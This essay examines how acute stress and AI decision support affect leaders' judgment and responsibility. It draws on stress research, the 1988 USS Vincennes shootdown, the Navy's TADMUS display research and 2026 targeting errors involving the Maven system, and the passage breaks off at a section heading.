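# AI decision support for leaders under acute stress: keeping human judgment and responsibility

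## Judgment, acute stress and decision support: the basic concepts

AI decision support is software that gathers information, analyses it or recommends a course of action while a person formally decides. Clinicians, military commanders, emergency managers and company executives use such tools, sometimes with only minutes to act and lives at stake. Suppose a fire officer commands six firefighters who are searching a burning warehouse for a missing night watchman. Smoke hides the roof, nobody has found the building plans, and the radio channel is crowded. A tablet in the command vehicle, connected to thermal cameras and to sensors on the crew's equipment, recommends withdrawing everyone at once. Withdrawing may let the watchman die needlessly if the roof would have held, but continuing the search may kill the six firefighters as well if it collapses. The officer has perhaps four minutes to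 choose, and the order will go out under the officer's name whether or not it follows the recommendation.

The officer is exercising executive judgment, the judgment of a person with authority to commit an organisation. Psychologists use a similar term, *executive functions*, for the mental abilities of holding information in mind, switching between views and suppressing impulses. People have these abilities whether or not they hold such authority. Both concepts matter here because stress affects executive functions, and executive judgment depends on them.

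### Relying on a machine too much or too little

The recommendation on the tablet may be based on heat readings that no person could see, or on a broken sensor. Automation bias is the habit of relying on a system's output more than its reliability warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) describe two forms in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction, as the officer would by evacuating a sound building because of the broken sensor. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. The first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, fits the second form. The software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who had been watching a film and had ignored alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, was killed.

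Automation bias can occur without time pressure. Kahn and colleagues also cite the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, because people found mass embezzlement easier to believe than a software fault. They note that stress can make automation bias worse or milder, but do not elaborate.

The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the rejection of a system's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, people who had seen a forecasting algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster.

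Appropriate reliance lies between the two and means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes it from trust, which is an attitude, and from reliance, which is the observable act of following advice. An example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. An officer who accepts every answer makes 90 right decisions but shows no discernment. A second officer rejects eight of the ten wrong answers but also twelve correct ones, and so makes only 86 right decisions, 78 by agreeing and eight by refusing. When there are only two options, overruling the system improves the results only if more than half of the overrulings are justified, which gets harder to achieve as the system gets more accurate.

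Most of the evidence on this comes from novices. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used people with no special competence in the task. A fire officer with twenty years of service might be better than a student volunteer at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, or might just overrule the machine more often.

### What acute stress does to thinking

Acute stress is a short, intense bodily and mental response to threat or overload. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) describes its two main channels. The sympathetic nervous system quickly releases adrenaline and noradrenaline, and a slower hormonal chain ends in the release of cortisol. Skin conductance, pupil size and heart rate change almost at once, whereas cortisol typically peaks 30 to 60 minutes after the event, according to *Neither Threat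 of Shock nor Acute Psychosocial Stress Affects Ambiguity Attitudes*. An officer four minutes into an emergency is therefore in a different bodily state from one who is an hour into it.

Researchers have two standard ways to trigger the stress response. In the cold pressor task, a volunteer holds a hand in near-freezing water. In the Trier Social Stress Test, a volunteer gives a speech and does mental arithmetic aloud in front of evaluators. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) pooled 51 experiments of this general kind, with 2,486 participants, and sorted the cognitive tasks by the ability each one tests.

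| Ability | What the fire officer needs it for | Effect of acute stress (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Keeping six positions in mind while a radio report changes one of them | −0.20 |
| Cognitive flexibility | Giving up the theory of a ground-floor fire when the signs point elsewhere | −0.30 |
| Cognitive inhibition | Shutting out radio traffic that does not matter | −0.21 |
| Response inhibition | Holding back an order that is already half spoken | +0.30 |

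The measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between the average scores of the stressed and unstressed groups, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.20 puts the average stressed person at about the 42nd percentile of unstressed people. This effect is small and doesn't mean that stressed leaders are unable to think, but it varies with the task. Shields and colleagues found almost no impairment when a task put a light load on working memory (−0.05, not statistically significant), but −0.30 under a heavy load. Harsher stressors caused more impairment. For heavy loads in the most carefully controlled experiments, their model gave −0.52, or roughly the 30th percentile. A warehouse fire with a crowded radio channel puts a heavy load on a leader's working memory.

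Three of the four figures need caution. The one for flexibility comes from only six studies and 280 people, and its confidence interval runs from −0.58 to almost zero. The two for inhibition depend on how the tasks are classified. Dang (2017), in a commentary also titled *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, argued that Shields and colleagues had put several tasks in the wrong category, so the contrast between the two figures might be misleading. Shields (2017), in a published *Response*, answered that the classification followed earlier research and that Dang's alternative had less support in the literature. The figure for working memory is based on 34 studies, the most of the four.

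In *Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2016), Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand combined 32 datasets covering 1,829 people to examine how stress affects choices with uncertain outcomes. Overall, stressed participants made somewhat more disadvantageous, reward-seeking and risky choices (d = 0.17, on much the same scale as g). The effect was larger in tasks where seeking rewards was a losing strategy (0.26) and almost zero in the other tasks (0.01). *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* describes the two mechanisms Starcke and Brand proposed. Stress may alter dopamine release so that immediate, high rewards influence choices more than possible losses do, and it may weaken the prefrontal control needed to go through all the options in order.

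Later work has cast doubt on the first of these. Forbes and colleagues pooled 11 experiments on whether acute stress makes people prefer a small sum now to a larger sum later, and found no reliable effect (−0.18, with an interval from −0.57 to 0.20). An earlier meta-analysis had found a sizeable effect, but it combined studies of laboratory stress with questionnaires about stressful lives. *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making* (Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues, 2016) tested 120 people on two days each and found no effect of stress on their choices. *The Effects of psychosocial stress on Social and Non-social Decision-making* (Kluwe-Schiavon, 2023) reviewed 27 studies that used the Trier test and found that effects on non-social decisions depended on sex, the delay between the stressor and the decision task, and how anxious the person was to begin with.

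So there is weak evidence that stress changes what people want, and better evidence that it reduces working memory, which is what they can hold and rearrange in their heads. *Acute Stress and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports the same division in a single experiment, where stress impaired the sophisticated choice strategies that need working memory but not simpler ones. This is not settled, since Forbes and colleagues mention a replication that did not find more habitual behaviour after stress.

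*Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress* reports that giving participants the drug form of cortisol lowered their metacognitive efficiency, roughly the degree to which a person's confidence tracks whether they are correct. A leader with reduced metacognitive efficiency has a poorer basis for deciding when to overrule a machine. However, the drug mimics only one part of the stress response, and Shields and colleagues found that cortisol alone did not reproduce the effects of stress on executive functions.

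### Stress, time pressure, workload and stakes

Acute stress is a response inside a person. Time pressure is a feature of the task, which allows too little time for the thinking it requires. Workload is the amount a person has to attend to and do at once, and stakes are the consequences of getting it wrong. All three can provoke stress, but none guarantees it. A chess player in a blitz game is under severe time pressure but may be enjoying it, and a volunteer who reads on a screen that "a patient will die" faces high stakes only in a hypothetical scenario. Researchers blur these distinctions. The search for *The effects of stress on surgical performance*, a 2024 review, had to include "cognitive load" and "anxiety" because researchers use them as synonyms for stress.

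*Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* (Doroc, Yadav and Murawski, 2025) reports an experiment in which 42 people, mostly university students, solved packing puzzles on two separate days, once after the Trier test and once after a harmless imitation of it. In each puzzle, participants saw eight items with weights and values and had up to 40 seconds to decide whether some combination reached a target value without exceeding a weight limit. Every puzzle had a correct answer, so taste and attitude to risk could not confound the result. The main analysis covered the 27 participants whose cortisol rose clearly. Among them, a one standard deviation increase in the cortisol measure was associated with a 1.7 percentage point drop in accuracy.

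The researchers then split the puzzles by whether the participant had used the full 40 seconds. When time ran out, accuracy was 5.7 points lower in the stress session than in the control session. When it did not, the difference was about one point and not significant. Doroc (2026) concludes in *Stressed and rushed?*, a plain-language account, that stress had little effect without time pressure. This is plausible and fits the idea that stress reduces a reserve people need only when a task leaves little slack. But the analysis was unplanned, and the study was not preregistered. Time pressure was also not randomly assigned. Every puzzle had the same limit, and stress made running out of time more likely, so the timed-out puzzles may differ from the others in ways the comparison cannot separate from the effect of time pressure.

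Students in a laboratory also face much milder conditions than people at a warehouse fire. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a 2026 review, describes studies under harsher conditions. In one, officers' heart rates rose from about 86 to 181 beats a minute when they faced an armed attacker, and in another, return fire cut shooting accuracy from 85 to 80 per cent. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Vicki LeBlanc and colleagues with paramedics in a simulated cardiac case. Under high stress, the paramedics still carried out their well-rehearsed checklist actions, but their communication, later recall of the case and overall performance ratings declined. Appraisal also matters, because people who judge that their resources match the demand tend to perform better than those who feel outmatched.

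### How experienced people decide in minutes

Laboratory volunteers mostly choose among options given to them, which fire officers seldom do. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fireground commanders about hard decisions. They expected to hear how the commanders had compared alternatives, but the commanders mostly denied comparing any. Klein built the recognition-primed decision model from their accounts. In this model, an experienced person recognises a situation as a familiar type, which gives them a sense of which cues matter, what should happen next, which goals are realistic and what people usually do. They then imagine taking the usual action. If it works in their imagination, they do it; if it fails, they adjust it or imagine another. They take the first option that will do, without comparing several to find the best.

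In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein tells of a lieutenant whose crew was hosing a kitchen fire in a small house. The water had less effect than it should have, and the living room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that size. The lieutenant could not explain the mismatch but ordered everyone out. Moments later, the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The main fire was in a basement the lieutenant had not known existed. The lieutenant had recognized a familiar type of fire and expected it to behave accordingly, and took it as a warning when it did not.

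Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman set out the model's limits in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Intuition of this sort is trustworthy only when the environment is regular enough to have patterns and the person has had the practice and feedback to learn them. House fires come close to meeting these conditions, unlike once-in-a-career disasters.

The effect of stress on recognition must partly be inferred. Matching cues to a stored pattern makes modest demands on working memory, so it should hold up fairly well, as the paramedics' checklists did. Imagining how an action would unfold and noticing that the pattern does not fit demand more, and they rely on the abilities that Shields and colleagues found weakened. A machine's recommendation gives the officer a ready-made option but leaves the officer to test it in imagination, which is the step stress is most likely to impair.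 The officer may also lack the information needed for this test. Hou and colleagues, who interviewed 25 emergency clinicians about AI, warn from earlier research that stepwise recommendations can displace a clinician's own understanding of where a case is heading, and that an opaque system makes it hard to notice when its assumptions conflict with the scene.

### Four places where a machine can help

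Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), divided the work that a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The machine can do none, some or all of the work at each stage. Their scale for choosing an action runs from the machine offering no help, through listing the options and suggesting one, to acting unless a person objects within a set time, and finally to acting without telling anyone.

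Four versions of the officer's tablet show what changes across these stages. The first only gathers information: it collects fourteen camera and sensor feeds and displays the three it ranks most relevant. The officer interprets those three, but a ranking rule that someone wrote has already excluded the other eleven.

The second version also analyses the feeds and replaces them with one line: roof failure within fifteen minutes, 70 per cent. The usefulness of that figure depends on the system's calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If the system is well calibrated, roofs fail in about 70 of every 100 cases to which it gives that number. The officer cannot check this on the night, and can no longer see that the estimate relies heavily on one sensor near a hot exhaust pipe. Although the system has not yet recommended anything, the officer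 has lost interpretive control, the ability to decide what the information means, question it and reach a different conclusion.

The third version includes the recommendation to withdraw. The officer can accept it with one tap or refuse it. Refusing now means working out an alternative in four minutes, under mental load, from evidence the screen no longer shows. If the roof then falls, the officer will also have to explain why they did not heed a written warning.

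The fourth version drafts the evacuation signal for every radio and starts a thirty-second countdown, during which the officer can cancel it. If the officer does nothing, the machine makes the decision and sends the signal.

Through the first three versions, the officer keeps the same formal authority, approves the same order and is named on the log, but does less of the reasoning each time. In a discussion of air traffic control, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed that a machine should do no more than suggest a preferred option unless the risk is low. The third tablet stays within that limit. Whether the officer is still deciding depends on things the limit doesn't cover, such as whether the feeds are one tap away and whether the officer had formed a view before the recommendation appeared.

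### Control and knowledge

Since Aristotle, philosophers with otherwise different theories have set two conditions for holding a person responsible for an act. The person must have had control, acting by choice and not under force, and must have known, or been in a position to know, what they were doing. Acute stress can weaken control by making it harder to change course, and knowledge by pushing facts out of working memory. Automation can weaken control by leaving only one workable option or imposing a countdown, and knowledge by showing a conclusion in place of the evidence. Neither stress nor automation is an automatic excuse. An officer who never tried to learn which sensors the tablet depends on is to blame for some of the ignorance, and so, perhaps, is a fire service that bought the tablet and gave no training. The fire causes the stress, whereas people design, buy and install the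 automation months ahead, usually in calm conditions.

The desired outcome is meaningful human control, which requires that a system's behaviour respond to human reasons and be traceable to a person who understands it. The outcome to avoid is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because a machine shaped the act. The officer's signature on the evacuation order shows who had the authority, but it does not establish meaningful human control or rule out a responsibility gap, because both depend on what the officer understood and could still have changed.

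## The USS Vincennes and the US Navy's programme to support commanders under stress

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying its scheduled route from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. All of the about 290 people on board died. The ship's combat system, Aegis, which linked a long-range radar to computers and displays, had tracked the airliner accurately from takeoff. The captain, Will Rogers, fired because he believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards his ship.

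Aegis stored its data on magnetic tape, so investigators could compare the data with what the crew remembered seeing and saying. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and two of his superiors, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe, added comments as his report went up the chain of command. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains the report and both sets of comments.

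### From takeoff to missile launch

The *Vincennes* was already fighting when the airliner appeared. Iranian gunboats had fired on its helicopter at about 06:15 GMT, and at 06:43 the cruiser and the frigate USS *Montgomery* opened fire on the boats. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, from an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. Distances in the table are in nautical miles from the *Vincennes*.

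| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New contact at 47 miles, sending civilian code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48–06:49 | 2,500 feet at 44 miles, climbing | The ship sends its first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet at 34 miles, still sending only 6760 | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14. Another operator tags the contact "F-14" on the large screens. One of the ship's two main guns jams |
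| 06:51 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles | The air-warfare officer tells the regional commander that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away. Another officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raises a hand to acknowledge this |
| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet at 20 miles, climbing | Rogers holds fire. Several crew members later remember a descent starting about now |
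| 06:53 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles, 371 knots | Altitude reports are correct until about 15 miles, then change to "descending" |
| 06:54 | 12,950 feet at 10 miles, 385 knots | Rogers turns the firing key and two missiles leave the ship |

The first missile hit the Airbus at 13,500 feet, eight miles away. The airliner was still climbing and still inside its assigned airway.

The F-14 identification came from a coded reply, which aircraft send when interrogated by radio. Any aircraft can send the type called Mode III, but only military aircraft send Mode II. The Airbus sent Mode III throughout, but the identification supervisor saw a Mode II code on a separate indicator, which picked up replies from only one range at a time. The range setting did not follow a selected aircraft as it flew, and the supervisor left it unchanged for almost 90 seconds, so the indicator was still picking up replies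 from near Bandar Abbas after the airliner had left. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, and Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the Mode II reply. The main Aegis computer never attached a Mode II code to the airliner.

A crew member also checked the airline timetable but overlooked the flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* partly attributes this to the dark control room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure.

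Rogers later listed more than a dozen reasons for firing. Several were true but would have fitted an airliner as well as a fighter. The aircraft was heading towards him, as any flight on that route would have been. Its pilots did not answer the radio, but they were busy climbing and dealing with air traffic control, and were probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency. F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Two other reasons were false, because the aircraft was not transmitting a military code or losing altitude. The error about altitude was especially important because Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

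When his air-warfare officer asked to engage the aircraft at 20 miles, Rogers waited because the ship had detected no radar emissions matching an F-14. He had known of the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. For most of that time, his display was set to the gunboats, which he thought were the more immediate danger, and he followed the aircraft through spoken reports.

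The three senior officers disagreed about whether correct information would have changed the outcome. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought this unlikely, because the first such report came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, and an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked. He added that without the F-14 label the contact would have stayed "assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

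A better display might have saved the airliner, although Crowe's argument implies that it would not have. If the crew had assumed hostility from the start and nothing on a screen could have disproved it in time, Rogers would have acted the same way whether he heard "climbing, civilian code only" or "descending F-14". That is hard to believe, since he had already held fire once because a piece of evidence was missing.

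### Did the display fail the crew, or did the crew reject the data?

One interpretation is that the display design was at fault. Rogers and his senior officers shared four large screens that showed each contact's position and any label an operator had typed, but could not show altitude in real time. Everyone could therefore still see the label "F-14", while the altitude, which was evidence against it, appeared only on individual consoles. The consoles showed altitude only as a number, and Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison point out in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that users of such systems had to remember the previous value to know whether it was rising or falling. Fogarty recommended reassessing the large screens so that they could show altitude, and finding a way to make the code indicator follow the selected aircraft. Crowe asked for displays that separated crucial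 information from the rest.

Yet the display did not make the mistake inevitable. The air-warfare officer had the correct altitude on the console in front of him but did not look at it. The petty officer who called out the descent had a read-out that showed a climb, and his reports had been accurate until the last 15 miles. The ship's organisation also contributed. The air-warfare officer was doubling as a radio operator, the coordinator who might have double-checked the reports was inexperienced, and so many people were using the internal voice circuit that messages were hard to get across.

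Kahn and colleagues instead read the case as algorithm aversion, because the crew had correct machine data and acted against it. The best evidence for this is the air-warfare officer's testimony that data meant nothing to him because he "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. But Aegis gave no advice about what the aircraft was, so the crew had none to reject. Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify aircraft types. The report also doesn't describe anyone seeing the climb on a screen and disbelieving it, and the officer trusted his colleagues without checking what they told him.

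The F-14 error is closer to automation bias, because the supervisor trusted a misleading indicator. Within about four minutes, the same crew trusted one device too much and neglected another, so neither label covers the whole case. The tapes cannot settle the question, because they did not record what Rogers and the air-warfare officer did at their own consoles.

A third explanation is stress. The navy sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfilment", meaning that once the petty officer was sure he was watching an F-14 attack, he unconsciously distorted the data to fit. This is plausible, but nobody had measured stress on board, and the two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed. Fogarty also considered two simpler errors. Others might have misheard the falling range as altitude when the petty officer called it out, or he might have confused the two figures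 on his read-out. Some of the testimony is also unreliable. Fogarty traced one crew member's memory of 7,800 feet to the altitude of the wreckage 33 seconds after the missile struck.

The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, provides a rough comparison. Two members of its crew recalled identifying the contact as a passenger flight, and its captain judged the aircraft no threat. However, the *Sides* was not in a gun battle, and the airliner was not flying straight at it.

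No American officer took formal blame. Crist gave the air-warfare officer a non-punitive letter of censure for passing on information he had not checked, but Crowe recommended withdrawing it and the Secretary of Defense agreed. Crowe argued that a captain in combat has to rely on subordinates and cannot verify every report, and he placed the principal responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. By that reasoning, Rogers was not at fault for trusting the air-warfare officer, nor was that officer at fault for trusting the petty officers, which leaves nobody responsible for the false altitude.

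### The USS Stark and the opposite mistake

Thirteen months earlier, on 17 May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft approached the frigate USS *Stark* in the Gulf. The ship's captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat and held his fire. It attacked, killing 37 of his crew. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) wrongly gives the number of dead as 27.

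After the attack on the *Stark*, American commanders received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. Fogarty listed that attack among the influences on Rogers's decision. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region issued 150 radio challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial ones. A crew judging from those figures would expect a challenged aircraft to be military. But the Oman control centre handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in a single week that July, and most of them never looked suspicious enough to challenge.

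A captain who is quicker to fire is less likely to let the ship be hit, as the *Stark* was, but more likely to shoot down an airliner, as the *Vincennes* did with Flight 655. Captains can reduce both risks only by getting better at telling hostile aircraft from harmless ones.

### What experienced officers got wrong in the laboratory

That was the aim of Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a navy research programme that began around 1990. Fogarty had recommended a study of how stress affects crews on modern warships, and the programme's founders cited both the *Stark* and the *Vincennes*. One of its main papers, *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996), misdates the *Vincennes* shooting to 1986.

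The researchers first watched teams use existing displays. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) reports on ten sessions in a simulated Aegis control room. In the scenarios, set in the Persian Gulf, aircraft of uncertain origin approached and ignored warnings. Like many real encounters, the scenarios ended without revealing what the pilots had intended. Observers noted 147 errors, although the printed total is 148. The most common error was losing the overall tactical picture, which happened 33 times, 18 of them in a single scenario. In 21 cases a team did not act on a message from one of its members, and in six it failed to verify a reported contact.

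A captain can also test an aircraft's intentions, for instance by changing the ship's course and watching whether the aircraft follows. Only one team tried this.

Morrison and colleagues describe the memory lapses and biases behind such errors. Experienced officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered a descending aircraft as ascending, and credited an action to the wrong contact. Some kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of new information. Time pressure and ambiguity made these biases worse. The altitude error is the most telling because it occurred in a laboratory, where nobody was in danger. An overloaded memory may therefore have been enough to cause the mistake on the *Vincennes*, even without fear.

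The researchers also drew on an analysis of how these officers think. In 87 per cent of the exchanges about what was happening, the officers matched events to patterns they had met before, and in 12 per cent they built a story to explain the facts. When choosing an action, 94 per cent of the time they picked a standard tactic that fitted the situation. This resembles the recognition-primed decision-making that Klein found among fireground commanders, so the designers built their system around that model.

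### Six displays for two kinds of reasoning

The prototype served the captain and the tactical action officer, the captain's main deputy in the control room. It had six modules.

| Module | What it displayed | The reasoning it served |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | Current position, course, speed and altitude of a selected aircraft, with the system's verdict of threat or non-threat | Reading the facts quickly |
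| Track history | A graph of the aircraft's movements, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's | Recognising a pattern |
| Response manager | Planned actions as bars showing the earliest and latest useful moment for each | Recalling the standard response to a recognised pattern |
| Comparison to normal values | Whether each measurement fitted a typical threat or non-threat | Recognising a pattern, one feature at a time |
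| Basis for assessment | Evidence for a conclusion, evidence against it and the assumptions it needed | Building an explanation and weighing evidence |
| Track priority list and alerts | The most urgent contacts, their latest alerts and the next action for each | Dividing attention between contacts |

On the *Vincennes*, the track history would have shown Flight 655 as a steadily rising line, so nobody would have had to compare numbers from memory. The second version of the system added an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

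The basis-for-assessment module addressed the habit of clinging to a first impression. It treated each piece of data as support for one of a fixed set of possible conclusions. If a fact contradicted a conclusion, the module listed the assumption that would explain it away. For example, to treat an aircraft as a threat, an officer might have to assume that it carried a weapon, and could then send a friendly aircraft to check. For Flight 655, the module would have shown the climb and the civilian code as evidence against an attack, and the false Mode II reading, if someone had entered it, as evidence for one.

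Hutchins and colleagues distinguish a command display, which shows the user what to do, from a status display, which shows the situation and lets the user draw the conclusion. They chose status displays because an officer who receives only an order to fire has to infer the reasons for it. The response manager combined the two by showing both an action and why it was timely. In 1993 the designers planned to filter out irrelevant contacts, but by 1996 they had decided not to filter the data because officers who tried early versions wanted to see it raw before deciding to fire.

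This protected the officers' control over interpretation, but not completely. The system still judged whether an aircraft was a threat and ranked the contacts by urgency. Officers who tested it asked to be able to override both.

### The evaluation with eight teams

Kelly, Hutchins and Morrison reported an evaluation of the prototype in 1996, and Morrison and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment. Eight teams of expert naval officers each worked through four simulated peacekeeping scenarios, making 32 runs in all. Each team had the prototype alongside its usual displays in two scenarios and only the usual displays in the other two, and the researchers varied the order. The scenarios created time pressure and a heavy workload by presenting many ambiguous contacts in a short time, but the researchers did not induce acute stress or report any bodily measure of it.

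At set moments the experimenters asked each team which contacts mattered most and compared the answers with the choices of five independent experts. Teams with the prototype named significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through the scenarios. Late in the scenarios there was no difference, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious by then. Teams with the prototype were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They issued about as many warnings as they did without it, and pointed fire-control radar at about as many aircraft.

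The teams also exchanged sensor data less often when the prototype was available (t(15) = 2.16, p < 0.05), presumably because they could read the data themselves. According to the paper's abstract, they also made significantly fewer communications to clarify the situation, but the paper includes no significance test for this. The share of talk devoted to critical contacts did not change significantly (t(15) = 0.96).

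Observers found the officers attending to the prototype in 66 per cent of one-minute samples. The officers rated it 5.97 out of 7 for usefulness and 4.16 out of 5 for ease of use. They used the quick-look modules most, including the track history and the response manager. They said the basis for assessment helped when data conflicted and they had time to use it. The officers on the *Vincennes* might not have had that time. The test officers disliked the comparison to normal values and did not use it as intended, so the designers dropped it from the second version.

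These are good results for a small experiment, and they come from experts. But the improvement in defensive action is relevant to errors like the *Stark*'s, and the evidence is weaker for errors like the *Vincennes*'s. Officers rated the basis for assessment highly for helping to avoid attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but the paper does not report whether teams fired on fewer of them. The experiment also could not show which modules produced the benefit.

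### What the programme learned about stress and training

A separate part of TADMUS did try to vary stress, in a test of team training that did not involve the prototype. *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) analysed six five-person teams of students at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey. Each team worked through high-stress and low-stress scenarios before and after a training session. Two teams were controls, and the other four learned to watch for overloaded colleagues and pass on information without being asked. Two of those four also heard regular summaries of the situation from their tactical action officer.

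Green concluded that the training changed performance but found no conclusive effect of the stress level. Stress may still impair performance, because a study of six teams can detect only large effects. The stress also came from busier scenarios in a safe room, which may have been too mild.

The programme's last experiment combined the display with training. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes a plan to compare eight six-person teams that had both with eight that had neither. This comparison could show whether the combination worked but not which part was responsible, although five earlier teams had used the display without the training. The researchers had identified 77 learning objectives in the programme's earlier work, of which only 11 concerned managing stress. To save time, they gave priority to decision-making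 and teamwork, so the experiment did not concentrate on stress.

The prototype was slow to move from the laboratory to ships. Schmorrow (1998), in *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, tested the second version against three targets. It met the target for satisfaction but missed those for ease of use and 90 per cent successful task completion. All the participants said they enjoyed using it despite these failures, so such a tool should not be judged by whether officers like it. The navy planned a shipboard test for 1999, but in June of that year researchers were still running the prototype beside a simulator at a naval school, with no software link between the two. The training had progressed further by then, as a separate programme had adapted one of its methods, in which teams review their own teamwork after an exercise, for use by instructors on ships.

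### What carries over to current AI

The prototype followed rules written by people and used no machine learning. When its basis-for-assessment module listed the evidence for calling an aircraft a threat, the list was therefore a full account of how the system had reached that assessment. A current AI model can produce a similar list, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its answer.

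The findings about people should last longer, because officers' memories have not changed since the 1990s. A commander who can see a trend on a display does not have to remember it, whether the software follows rules or learns from data. Any system that turns uncertain readings into a short label could also repeat the problem with the F-14 tag, which the crew kept using from the shared screen after the reading behind it had disappeared.

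The evaluation provides much less evidence about appropriate reliance, because Morrison and colleagues report no runs in which the prototype's assessment was wrong. Their results show that expert officers can perform better with a well-designed display of sound information, but not whether the same officers would notice a mistake if the system displayed a confident assessment of "threat" with three minutes left.

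## Two errors in the Iran war of 2026: the Minab school and the Chinese ship

In 2026, American commanders at war with Iran acted on two wrong assessments. On 28 February, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The mistake about the school had been in a database for years. In the spring, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because an intelligence report wrongly described its cargo as parts for nuclear weapons, a mistake that came from an AI chatbot.

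### From raw data to a commander's approval

In both cases the commanders depended on work that software had helped to prepare. The main system for planning strikes, the Maven Smart System, grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained software to recognise people and vehicles in drone footage. Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir replaced it, as *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties.

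Maven does some of the work at each of the first three stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished. It gathers data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, radar and reports from informants, according to Калинин (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий* ("Failure of intelligence and technology"), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting for the Ukrainian magazine Focus. Computer vision picks out objects in the images, and a language model, Anthropic's Claude, scans and summarizes documents. The system can then suggest targets, rank them and recommend munitions. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes staff who click and drag their way through a plan in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take. A commander then approves or refuses the strike.

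Accounts differ on how far the software chooses the targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude and Maven suggested about 1,000 on the first day of the war. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven to identify points of interest. These accounts may describe the same process, in which the software identifies points of interest and officers select some of them as targets.

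The building in Minab probably became a target in a different way. Albergotti's sources said it would have been a "deliberate" target, one that planners select long in advance. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of such targets that goes back decades, and military lawyers examine it. Human reviewers look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone asked for one for the Minab building.

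### How a school stayed on the target list

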